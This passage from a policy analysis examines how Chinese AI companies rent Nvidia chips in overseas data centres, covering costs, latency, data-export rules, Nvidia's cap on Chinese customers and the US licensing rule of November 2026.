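The largest training run that rented chips can support depends on how they are divided among sites, as well as on how many there are. Tencent's lease from Oracle covers 100,000 chips in several data centres. If they were all H100s in one cluster, they could do a run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. If they were divided equally among four unconnected sites, each site could do a separate run of only about 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, although Tencent would have the same total capacity for experiments and inference.

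DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor, by contrast, has enough chips in one place for a training run of about 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, larger than Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next big model. Such a run would require one customer to have the whole campus, with all the buildings linked.

Small clusters are much better suited to reinforcement learning than to pre-training. In reinforcement learning, most of the computing goes into generating the model's attempts at problems, which many separate machines can do at once. The machines need only send back the attempts and scores, and occasionally receive an updated copy of the model. A model of V3's size is about 670 gigabytes in 8-bit form, so sending a new copy over an ordinary 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about nine minutes.

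### Does distance rule out training abroad?

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies probably cannot use their rented computing power for large-scale training "due to latency requirements". Latency is the time data takes to travel over a network. A reader commented on the article that latency between China and overseas data centres should not prevent training, and that restrictions on exporting Chinese user data are probably a bigger obstacle.

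An engineer in Beijing can train a model on rented chips in Johor, about 4,500 kilometres away, despite the delay in sending data between them. Light in an optical fibre needs about 45 milliseconds for the round trip, and real cables take longer routes. That delay would severely slow training if it fell between chips that exchange data many times a second, but those chips are next to each other in Johor. The engineer only starts the job, watches its progress and downloads the result.

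Moving the training data is not much of an obstacle either. The 14.8 trillion tokens used for V3 would be roughly 60 terabytes of plain text, which a 10-gigabit connection can transfer in about 13 hours. Video would take far longer, but a company can also carry data on hard drives, as Chinese engineers did when they flew to Kuala Lumpur in 2025.

ChinaTalk's claim holds if it means using all the rented chips for one training run, since some are in South-East Asia and others in Europe and the United States. It would also hold for a company that tried to combine a cluster in Malaysia with one in China. But a company with 15,000 linked chips at one foreign site can use all of them for training.

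Distance also matters little for chatbots. The data centre produces the whole answer, so distance adds a delay of about a tenth of a second only once, before the first words appear. Distance matters more for services that must respond almost immediately, such as voice conversation and the ranking of videos while a user scrolls.

### Chinese data rules

China restricts what data companies may send abroad. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued rules in March 2024 that generally require a company to pass a government security assessment before it exports the personal information of more than 1 million people in a year. The threshold is 10,000 people for sensitive information, such as medical or financial records. Exports below these thresholds may still require a standard contract or certification. A company also needs an assessment to export "important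 data", which covers information the government considers relevant to national security or the economy.

These rules have little effect on most pre-training, because it mainly uses public text and code. A company's subsidiary in Singapore can collect much of this from the internet without sending anything out of China. Training on Chinese users' chatbot conversations would be harder to do abroad, as would customising a model for a Chinese bank or hospital.

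The Financial Times article carried by The Irish Times describes the same division of work. It says companies have to customise models for local clients inside China because Beijing bars them from taking private data out of the country. The reader of ChinaTalk's article is therefore right that data rules are a bigger constraint than latency, but the rules apply to particular kinds of data rather than to all training.

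Restrictions on exporting data affect inference too. People put names, health problems and business secrets into chatbots, so a company that serves Chinese users from Malaysia may be exporting personal data whenever they send a question. Surveillance and video recommendation also use large amounts of data about people in China. ChinaTalk estimates that recommendation systems and a mixed group of surveillance, military and industrial uses take up about 75,000 H100e, nearly a third of the computing power it counts for inference. Rented chips abroad are poorly suited to most of that work.

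Chips rented abroad are well suited to serving customers outside China. According to the Financial Times, Chinese companies also use their South-East Asian data centres to serve these customers as they compete for cloud business abroad. Using local sites keeps foreign customers' data out of China, which some may require, and leaves the chips in China free for domestic users. DeepSeek's many foreign users, however, rely on hardware in China, according to ChinaTalk.

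### Where leading Chinese models were trained

The best evidence of training abroad is the Financial Times's account of Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance, which makes Doubao. Tan makes the stronger claim that the companies "seem to have primarily relied" on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia for their most advanced models. The newspaper's account supports the claim that they trained abroad, but it doesn't show how much of each model's training happened there or whether it was pre-training, reinforcement learning or both.

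Alibaba appears to rent enough chips to train its models entirely on them. If Megaspeed installed the 17,928 B300s that its records suggest, Alibaba could have used them to train its largest early Qwen3 model again in about three days. Newer Qwen models may be many times bigger, but a model 20 times the size would take only about two months.

The evidence for Moonshot's Kimi K3 is less direct. Moonshot probably did some of its work on K3 outside China, given the White House official's accusation about chips in Thailand and the company's reported dependence on overseas computing power. Neither shows where the main training run took place.

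DeepSeek trained V3 and Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large on chips made for the Chinese market. They probably did so in China, since they could have rented faster chips abroad. These runs show that Chinese developers could train competitive models at home in 2024, when leading models were much smaller than they are now.

ChinaTalk points out that training needs the country's best chips, such as H800s and smuggled Blackwells, so China may have plenty of computing power for inference but too little for training. Rented chips therefore matter more for training than their 36% share of all Chinese computing power suggests.

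By a rough calculation from ChinaTalk's figures, about 670,000 H100e of strong Nvidia chips were inside China, two thirds of them smuggled. This excludes the H20, AMD's chips and all Chinese-made chips. Chinese companies rented about 1.03 million H100e abroad, or 61% of the combined total. The rented share is 54% with Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling, and would fall below half if the 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips reported in December 2026 were already in China earlier in the year.

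The calculation leaves out Huawei's chips, which developers can also train on, and assumes that all the rented chips are suitable for training. But it also counts every smuggled chip as part of a working cluster. ChinaTalk doubts that many smuggled chips are usable in large clusters, because Nvidia does not service them when they fail.

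## What limits the amount that can be rented

Before November 2026, US law did not limit how many chips a Chinese company could rent abroad. The total stayed at around 1 million H100e mainly because of cost and a worldwide chip shortage. Price is the main constraint for start-ups, while a company as rich as ByteDance has more trouble finding large clusters. Nvidia imposed its own limit in autumn 2026. The Chinese government discourages the use of American chips at home but appears not to have interfered with rentals abroad.

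### What rented chips cost

At the late-October index price of $7.72 per chip per hour, renting 10,000 B300s for a year would cost $676 million (10,000 × 8,760 hours × $7.72). At 40% utilisation, they could complete about three training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time.

By 28 November, after the US licensing rule took effect, the price was $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The two prices may come from different indices, so the real increase could be smaller than it looks. But rents were already rising before the rule. On 17 November, Nvidia's Colette Kress said that B300 rents had risen more than 60% since launch, according to Wang and Tan's *直击英伟达财报电话会，Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026). Some customers were renewing leases on H100-generation chips at twice the original price.

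Renting older chips therefore doesn't save much money. The table compares the yearly cost of 25,000 H100e, the computing power of 10,000 B300s. The H100 prices come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

| Chips and price | Price per chip-hour | Yearly cost of 25,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| B300, end of October | $7.72 | $676 million |
| B300, 28 November | $10.85 | $950 million |
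| H100, actual transactions, mid-October | $2.74 | $600 million |
| H100, advertised, mid-October | $3.53 | $773 million |
| Tencent's lease from Oracle, if the chips are H100s | $1.60 | $350 million |
| Tencent's lease from Oracle, if the chips are B300s | $1.60 | $140 million |

A start-up that cannot commit to five years and prepay billions of dollars, as Tencent did, probably has to pay closer to the index price.

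### What Chinese developers can afford

China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to an October 2026 study listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026) gives the totals as $11 billion and $105 billion a year. The Chinese companies' annual total is only slightly more than Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026.

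Zhang's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* gives Epoch AI's estimates of each company's revenue. The last column of the table shows how many B300s each company could rent at the October price if it spent all of this revenue on them.

| Company | Annualised AI revenue | B300s it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | $4 billion | 59,000 |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | 35,000 |
| Z.AI (also called Zhipu) | $1.8 billion | 27,000 |
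| Moonshot | $1 billion | 15,000 |
| DeepSeek | $1 billion | 15,000 |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | 12,000 |

Together, the six companies could rent about 163,000 B300s, or 407,000 H100e. That is well under half of what Chinese companies probably rent. The difference is possible because large customers pay less than the index price, Tencent is not among the six, and the biggest companies can use money from their other businesses. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of access to their models, not everything they earn with AI.

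A developer cannot spend all its revenue on training, because it also has to pay for the chips that serve its customers. MiniMax had a gross margin of about 18% in the first half of 2026, according to iFeng's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). That leaves about $140 million a year from revenue of $0.8 billion, enough for about 2,100 B300s. MiniMax's research spending was 2.5 times its revenue, according to Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026), so investors paid for most of the research.

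Low prices are one reason Chinese developers' revenue is small. Huxiu reports that a standard task costs $0.04 to $0.50 on most leading Chinese models and $2 to $4 on the most capable version of Claude. Some of that gap is probably because the Chinese models are smaller and need less computing. But Chinese and American developers rent chips in the same market, and a company that earns more from each chip can bid more for it.

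Most of these companies also publish their models' parameters, which lets other firms run the models and keep the income. Zhang cites an estimate that only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek. Z.AI released GLM 5.3 Flash in August 2026, and within 20 days its share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, fell from 88% to 22%.

Investors have made up much of the shortfall. Z.AI, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan, or about $27 billion, in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 9 billion yuan in all of 2025, according to iFeng. At the October price, $27 billion would rent nearly 400,000 B300s for a year. That is about as much computing power as all Chinese companies rent abroad, though the start-ups also have to pay staff and run their services.

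How much a start-up can rent depends heavily on how investors feel about AI. Moonshot's valuation, for example, rose from about $4 billion at the end of 2025 to $50 billion in August 2026. Selling a tenth of its shares at the later valuation would pay for renting 10,000 B300s for seven years, compared with about seven months at the earlier one.

The large internet companies have more money, but their finances are also strained. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* projects that 13 Chinese companies will invest 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in AI infrastructure in 2026, about double the 2025 total and about 17% of American spending on data centres. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu (the cash left after running costs and investment) fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026.

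American hyperscalers' cash flow has also collapsed, but they borrowed $163 billion in the same half-year, mainly by selling long-term bonds. Chinese AI companies rely on share sales and bank loans instead. Renting reduces the need to borrow because the operator finances the hardware, but large prepayments reduce that advantage. Tencent made about 51 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) of AI-related prepayments in the second quarter of 2026, nearly as much as it invested that quarter.

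### Competition for chips and data centres

Other customers were already using much of the 9 million H100e that King counted as available to rent, and American developers are competing for new capacity too. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from cloud companies, as Epoch AI notes, so they want the same kind of contract as ByteDance or Tencent. Anthropic mainly rents from Google and Amazon, and OpenAI from Microsoft, CoreWeave and Oracle, which also serves ByteDance and Tencent.

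Some of these contracts are very large. A planned campus in Ohio is to provide OpenAI with about 4.25 gigawatts under 20-year leases, and Nvidia has offered up to $105 billion in credit guarantees for it, according to Wang and Tan. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that would power about 3 million H100s, which have three times the computing power that all Chinese companies rent abroad. Newer chips would provide even more. The campus will take years to build, which shows how far ahead American developers are reserving capacity.

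Nvidia can't get chips made fast enough to meet demand. It reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. Kress said the company charges all customers the same price and ships chips once a customer has the money and a building ready for them. If a customer's credit rating is below investment grade, Nvidia may also check that someone has committed to rent the computing power.

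This practice favours customers like ByteDance that can sign long contracts, since a start-up's promise to pay for five years is worth less.

### The build-out in South-East Asia

Chinese companies face less competition for chips outside the United States, but there are also fewer chips there. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that the US has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%. The remaining 18% or so would be about 3.6 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. If most of the roughly 1 million H100e that Chinese companies rent is in countries other than the US and China, Chinese companies use more than a quarter of the AI computing power in those countries. The share may be lower now because the world total has grown.

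Much of the new capacity is in Malaysia and its neighbours. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, estimates American hyperscalers' investment in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand at more than $21 billion, and says that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new computing power. If all of that money went on Blackwell hardware at $70,000 per chip, it would buy about 300,000 chips, or 750,000 H100e. The real number must be lower, because some of the money goes on buildings and ordinary cloud services.

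The region is also taking business from Hong Kong. Doug Adams, who runs NTT Global Data Centers, told Asia Times that most customers in the area would rather be in or near Singapore. American companies have dropped plans for new undersea cables to Hong Kong over US security concerns, and some cables now go to Singapore, Taiwan or the Philippines instead.

Even without the rule, IFP's forecast of 2.8 million rented H100e in 2027 looks optimistic, because the region would have struggled to grow that fast. Adding 1.8 million rented H100e would take 720,000 Blackwell chips, with hardware costing about $50 billion. Nvidia sells that much in about six weeks, but operators would need to finance more than twice what American hyperscalers are investing in the three countries, and find enough power and buildings within a year.

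### Nvidia's limit on Chinese customers

Nvidia told cloud companies in autumn 2026 that they must sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers, the Financial Times reported on 3 November, citing five people familiar with the matter (Stan 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). The requirement covers only new contracts. Nvidia's sales staff and regional teams passed it on verbally, and the company neither confirmed nor denied it.

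Nvidia's limit on data center operators' business with Chinese customers applies worldwide, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* reports that operators must now track the Chinese share of their business. It is uncertain whether the limit is mandatory, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia limits data center business with China to 49%* (2026), and there is no public case of Nvidia refusing chips to an operator for exceeding it.

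The limit would hardly affect a company like Oracle, which does only a small part of its business with Chinese customers. It matters much more to operators that depend on one Chinese customer, as Nscale did on ByteDance in 2025. Aolani expects to have roughly 48,000 chips in early 2027. If Nvidia measured the limit in chips and applied it to all of them, Aolani could rent about 23,500 to Chinese customers, well short of the 36,000 reportedly planned for ByteDance. But the ByteDance deal may count as an existing contract.

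Such an operator could rent more chips to Chinese companies only after finding about as much business elsewhere. Sputnik reports that a Singaporean group told the Financial Times there are too few non-Chinese customers outside the United States. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes one provider as saying, "It will definitely hurt business."

An operator could also get around the limit by calling a customer Singaporean if it rents through a company registered there, as ByteDance does from Nscale, unless Nvidia looks at who owns that company. It is unclear whether "services" means revenue, chips or something else.

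Even if every operator obeyed the limit, Chinese companies could use up to 49% of the capacity outside the United States and China, or about 1.8 million H100e at the end of 2025. The limit would therefore have slowed growth and moved business towards large cloud companies more than it reduced the amount already rented. According to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), some sellers of Nvidia chips were refusing by late November to supply neoclouds that rent anything to Chinese firms.

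### Beijing's preference for Chinese chips

The Chinese government has held back imports of the H200. It also banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres in late 2025, Stan reports. When the United States decided to allow H200 exports, Chinese officials asked large technology companies to consider domestic chips first, according to Asia Times.

The food-delivery company Meituan said it had trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese-made processors, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. But most developers have not switched. Epoch AI studied more than 1,600 job advertisements from six Chinese AI companies, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot, and found that the companies still rely on Nvidia while exploring Chinese alternatives (*What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings*).

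There is no public sign that Beijing has told companies to stop renting Nvidia chips abroad, and its domestic policy seems to have encouraged them to do so. Asia Times reports that Chinese companies are looking for Nvidia chips in Singapore and Johor because officials want data centres in China to give priority to Huawei and other local suppliers. The rules on exporting data appear to be the only Chinese policy that directly limits these rentals.

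High chip prices in China add to the incentive to rent abroad. In October, a set of B300 chips that sold for about $600,000 abroad cost about $2.8 million in China, according to Sputnik's summary of the Financial Times report. Sputnik calls the set a rack, but at $600,000 it was probably an eight-chip server, since a 72-chip rack costs more than $3 million. The price in China would then be $350,000 per chip, enough to rent a B300 abroad for about five years at the October rental price.

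The government could also influence rentals through funding. iFeng reports that state funds and related institutions provide about a quarter of direct investment in China's AI industry. Rhodium Group expects state-led investment to remain focused on chips rather than AI developers, so public money is more likely to help Huawei make chips than to help Moonshot rent them.

### The limits for ByteDance and Moonshot

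ByteDance's tightest limit is probably the supply of large clusters. Even at the October price for B300s, 36,000 chips would cost $2.4 billion a year, which ByteDance can pay with income from its other businesses. Rhodium Group names ByteDance's enlarged spending plan as the biggest contributor to the growth of Chinese AI investment in 2026. Nvidia's limit comes second, because it most affects small operators like Aolani. Price comes third and Chinese policy last.

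Price limits Moonshot's renting the most, followed by supply, Nvidia's limit and Chinese policy. Renting 10,000 B300s at the October price would take two thirds of its revenue, before it paid for staff or other chips. Supply is a close second because the money Moonshot can now raise makes renting more affordable than it was a year ago. Nvidia's limit matters less because a start-up needs fewer chips, so an operator can more easily fit its order within the half of the business that can be Chinese. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reports that a lack of computing power was holding back Moonshot and other developers its writer visited. Either high prices or scarce chips could be the main cause.

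## How renting differs from owning chips

A rented chip does the same arithmetic as an owned one, but the company renting it can lose access at short notice. Once an H100 is in a data centre in China, the US cannot get it back, and the owner can use it until it breaks. If a Chinese company rents the same chip in Malaysia, the operator can disconnect the company within minutes.

A customer that loses access to rented chips keeps whatever it has already made with them. It can copy a finished model to China in minutes over a fast connection. Americans who wanted to leave access open argued that the US could cut it off later. Their opponents replied that a later cut-off would not recover what customers had already made.

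### What a customer can lose

A Chinese customer depends on the operator, the country where the chips are and the United States. The US acts mainly through the operator. Under the November 2026 rule, for example, data centres that already supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence or, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, "face future export restrictions". That threat is weaker against an operator that already has all the chips it wants.

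The US had even less power over foreign operators in 2023. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, considered a French cloud company with a data centre in Indonesia. At the time, the US could legally restrict the company's services to Chinese customers only if "US persons", such as American citizens or companies, took part in the sale. The company could avoid the restriction by keeping Americans out of its China sales team.

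Customers that pay in advance also risk losing money if the lease ends early. Tencent's upfront payment to Oracle covers about 18 months of its five-year lease, and it is not public whether Tencent would get any of it back. Alibaba's deposits with Megaspeed were refundable, at least on paper.

Renting shifts some of the risk to the operator, which still has to pay for the hardware if the customer leaves. Nanos and colleagues wrote in December 2026 that operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

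Even if its access is never cut off, a customer has less control over rented chips than over chips it owns. Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese companies seeking Nvidia's Rubin chips abroad may have to share capacity with others and wait for operators to install the chips. Sharing is less of a problem for a company like ByteDance, which can pay for a whole cluster.

### The case for open access in 2023

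The ability to end a lease was central to early arguments against a ban. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) pointed out that the US cannot control what happens to a chip after exporting it, whereas a cloud provider can see how much computing power a customer uses and stop supplying it at any time. The paper proposed that the US require providers to verify the identity of their largest customers, as banks do, and report high-risk ones to the government.

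Heim and Egan gave more detail in a December 2023 comment to BIS, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*. They recommended applying the checks to customers that use more than 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in an executive order that President Biden had just issued. Under their proposal, American providers would refuse that much computing power to companies on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, but could still sell it to other Chinese customers.

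Heim and Egan estimated that a training run of that size would take 48,000 H100s about 60 days and cost at least $350 million. Fewer than a dozen developers worked at that scale, so the checks would affect few customers. If new models proved dangerous, the US could restrict more Chinese companies. It would probably learn of the danger first, because American developers were ahead.

The threshold was too high to catch the models that mattered. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less computing power than the threshold, according to Kaplan's disclosure, and DeepSeek-V3 took only about a thirtieth of the threshold. Heim and Egan expected the government to revise the threshold, and they wanted providers to report the total computing power rented in each region every six months. But a threshold low enough to catch a run like V3's would also cover customers as small as INF Tech,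 so the government and providers would have many more customers to check.

In its comment on the October 2023 chip rule, CSET also advised against controls on American cloud companies. It expected controls to send customers to foreign providers, speed up China's chip industry and leave the US knowing less about Chinese AI. It thought the benefit would be small because few Chinese companies were likely to want American cloud services as long as the chips available in China were nearly as good as those elsewhere.

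That last condition no longer holds, and Chinese companies now rent chips abroad on a large scale. Earlier in 2023, CSET had written that renting abroad might become common if the performance gap grew significantly. Its estimate of the benefit of controls is now out of date, though its concerns about their drawbacks may still be right.

### Leverage and what it costs to wait

The US can threaten to cut off rented chips to win concessions or slow a dangerous AI project, but Tan notes that it "can pull this lever only once". If it acts too early, it gives up future leverage for a small immediate gain. IFP expected rented chips to make up a growing share of China's computing power, which could make a later cut-off more damaging.

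While the US waits, Chinese developers can continue training models on the chips. They can keep those models permanently, although each model's advantage is temporary. Moonshot, for example, usually replaces its main model every six months. Its engineers' experience and the methods they discover probably remain useful for longer, and a company can use a strong model to help train the next one. If a developer has published a model's parameters, no government can withdraw the copies.

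The US could use its control over rented chips more than once. It could cut off a single company, limit the size of clusters or restore access as part of a deal, which is the flexibility that Egan and Heim valued. But after the first serious cut-off, every other Chinese developer would have reason not to depend on rented chips, so later threats would be less effective.

Tan reports that supporters of restrictions argue that open access to rentals weakens the bargaining value of US licences for physical chips, because a Chinese company that can rent Blackwells has less need for an H200. But restrictions can provoke serious retaliation. When the US extended its export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of Chinese companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which the American defence industry needs. The two sides then suspended the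 measures for a year.

### What cloud providers can see

According to Tan, cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run on their chips, though they are technically able to. Some sell "confidential computing", which is designed to make inspection impossible. These practices seem to undermine the argument that renting lets the US observe Chinese AI development.

Heim and Egan reply that a provider can learn a lot without reading a customer's code or data. It already counts chip-hours for billing, which gives an upper limit on the size of a training run. Network traffic also helps distinguish training from inference. During training, chips exchange large amounts of data with each other in regular bursts, whereas a chatbot sends a steady stream of answers to many outside addresses and is less busy at night.

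A customer can hide how much computing power it uses in total by dividing its work among several providers. Heim and Egan suggest that providers compare customer lists using an encryption method that reveals only the large customers they have in common. They also want providers to ask who ultimately owns each customer, in order to expose shell companies. This check could have linked Alibaba to the Singaporean shell company it used to deal with Megaspeed, but only if the operator had asked and passed on an honest answer.

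American intelligence agencies may be able to learn more from American providers, because US surveillance law lets them collect information from those companies about foreigners abroad. But of the known deals with reported or inferred chip counts, only Tencent's lease from Oracle clearly involves an American operator. That lease accounts for between a third and a half of the deals' combined computing power. Most of the other deals are with companies from Singapore, Japan and Britain.

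Tan considers it an open question whether the intelligence outweighs the harm to security. The intelligence probably adds least to what is already known about developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, which publish their models for anyone to test. It could be more useful for finding military or other state-linked users.

### Income for American suppliers

Egan and Heim feared that a ban would reduce American companies' share of the markets for cloud services and chips. The million H100e that Chinese companies rent would amount to 400,000 Blackwell chips, and the hardware would cost about $28 billion at $70,000 per chip. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was nearly four times that in the quarter that ended in October 2026.

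The loss is smaller still while demand for chips exceeds supply, because Nvidia can sell the same chips to someone else. Operators in South-East Asia would have more trouble replacing their Chinese customers.

Nvidia also argues that access keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology, Tan reports. Supporters of restrictions answer that access helps Chinese developers catch up with American ones and take their customers. Both are possible, since a company can use Nvidia's software to train a model that competes with Claude.

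### Whether renting slows China's chip industry

If Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips, they may buy fewer Chinese ones, leaving chipmakers such as Huawei with less money and experience. Egan and Heim gave this as a reason not to cut off access, as did CSET. Renting slows the Chinese chip industry only if companies that lost their rentals would switch to Chinese chips, Chinese chipmakers could produce more, and the government leaves demand largely to the market rather than guaranteeing buyers.

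There is some evidence that companies switch to Huawei when they cannot get enough Nvidia chips. Caixin Global (2024) reported that Baidu and the speech-technology company iFlytek were considering Huawei's Ascend chips because Nvidia's H20s were in short supply. But these companies were replacing chips inside China. Developers rent abroad mainly for training, and TechSpot reports that they prefer Nvidia for that work because its software is mature. Renting therefore takes little inference business from Huawei.

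Chinese chipmakers could not replace the rented chips quickly. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Replacing computing power equal to a million H100s would take about 1.7 million 910Cs, more than two and a half times as many as ChinaTalk estimates Huawei has made. At the rate IFP forecasts for 2026, Huawei would need between two and a half and six and a half years to make that many.

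A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's production, and more orders would not solve it. The US separately bars HBM3e exports to China, the kind of memory used in the H200. Until Chinese manufacturers can make enough memory, extra demand would mostly raise prices.

The Chinese government also supports demand for domestic chips whatever happens abroad. Supply is so tight that officials oversee who gets the remaining high-end chips and favour Chinese products, according to Tom's Hardware's *China officials overseeing allocation of high-end AI chips, prioritizing homegrown options*. The government has intervened to give Huawei priority for the output of SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, according to OODA Loop. If Huawei can already sell everything it makes, it loses few sales to rentals abroad.

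Alibaba has rented chips abroad while developing its own. In September 2026, its chief executive called the new Zhenwu V900 the most powerful AI chip in China, according to Chan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. The company's capital spending rose 60% in the quarter that ended that month, to 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion). Renting did not stop Alibaba from trying to depend less on Nvidia, though it might have invested even more in its own chips if it had been unable to rent.

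The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that allowing H200 sales to China helped Chinese developers in the short term but did not appear to change the country's drive for self-sufficiency. Renting should have even less effect on that drive, because chips rented abroad do not take up space in Chinese data centres that domestic chips could fill.

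The claim is stronger for software. OODA Loop reports that Chinese developers have been rewriting code to run on Huawei's chips. A company that trains on Nvidia chips abroad has less reason to do so, and Huawei has fewer customers to find faults in its training systems. Renting therefore probably slows the adoption of Chinese chips for training more than it reduces the number of chips made.

The effect on production could become much larger once memory is no longer scarce. In IFP's 2027 forecast, Chinese companies rent 2.8 million H100e, nearly as much computing power as all their Chinese-made chips provide. If Huawei could make as many good chips as customers ordered, it could turn a large part of those rentals into sales.

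### The offset over one year and five years

Over a single year without a cut-off, a rented H100e is worth at least as much for training as an owned one. It may be worth more than a smuggled chip, which Nvidia will not repair. Over five years, its value depends heavily on the risk of losing access. If that risk is p at the end of each year and any cut-off is permanent, the expected number of years of use is:

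1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + (1 − p)³ + (1 − p)⁴

The table compares this with an owned chip that works for all five years. The last column assumes the customer switches after two years to chips 2.5 times as fast, roughly the difference between an H100 and a B200.

| Yearly risk of a cut-off | Expected years of use out of five | Expected work with faster chips after two years, in H100e-years |
|---|---|---|
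| 0% | 5.0 | 9.5 |
| 20% | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.6 |

At a 20% yearly risk of losing access, a rented chip provides about two thirds as much computing over five years as an owned one. If renting restores 45% of the loss from export controls in the first year, it would restore an average of about 30% over the five years, with everything else unchanged. At a 50% yearly risk, the average would be about 17%.

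Access to newer chips can outweigh the risk of a cut-off. At a 20% risk, a customer that upgrades can expect 5.7 H100e-years of work, compared with five from owning an H100, though the faster chips would cost more to rent. At a 50% risk, owning the H100 provides nearly twice as much work as renting. A developer that expects a cut-off therefore has good reason to use rented chips for its largest training runs first, and to use chips in China for the services it must keep running.

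## The US licensing rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the United States began to require a licence for advanced chips bound for any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than the computing power of about 758 H100s. Even the smallest known rentals are about seven times that size. But the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, and it works only if sellers can find out who will use the chips.

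### Earlier attempts to control remote access

For years the US government officially held that renting out computing power was not an export. BIS took that view in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's guide to the new rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS similarly reasoned that a foreigner could use a program on an American server without receiving an export, as long as they could not download it.

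In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal resembled the scheme Egan and Heim had suggested a few months earlier, and would have given the government information about rentals without stopping them. The department never put it into force.

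A year later, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and limited how much computing power most countries could import. Chips exported under an ordinary licence would have counted against the host country's allocation, while companies with a special authorisation would have had their own allocations, according to BIS guidance. The exception for small orders still required exporters to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, equivalent to about 200 H100s, according to JD Supra.

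The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted Chinese rentals indirectly, by slowing the growth of data centres in places like Malaysia. Chip companies and US allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. At the same time, BIS warned suppliers that they might need a licence if they knew a foreign cloud company would train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Ordinary commercial training remained unrestricted.

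In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote use. The bill was still not law in early December, when Nanos and colleagues listed it as pending legislation.

In August 2026 the enforcement branch of BIS began reviewing how Chinese companies reach Nvidia chips abroad. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, which scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest American models. The reviewers drew up one list of countries with black markets in restricted chips and another of countries where Chinese companies used such chips remotely. The Next Web called the second list unusual because remote use was legal. It also reported that the Commerce Department had shelved several draft rules, including one to restrict sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

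### How the rule came about

BIS normally drafts chip rules and then asks other departments for comments. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this one, as BIS stated in its press release. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told the Wall Street Journal that this showed Commerce had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end", according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026).

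That is McGuire's inference, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had made a similar complaint the week before, saying that Commerce had stood in the way while other agencies pushed for months for action on Megaspeed and chip exports. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help Commerce answer its critics. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied President Trump to keep the controls loose, stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive a few days before the rule came out.

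The dispute could affect how strictly BIS applies the rule. BIS is responsible for deciding on licences and finding violations, and it is part of the department that reportedly opposed the rule.

Commerce used a 2018 export control law to issue the 132-page rule without asking for comments first, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still change the details.

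### Which chips, sellers and customers it covers

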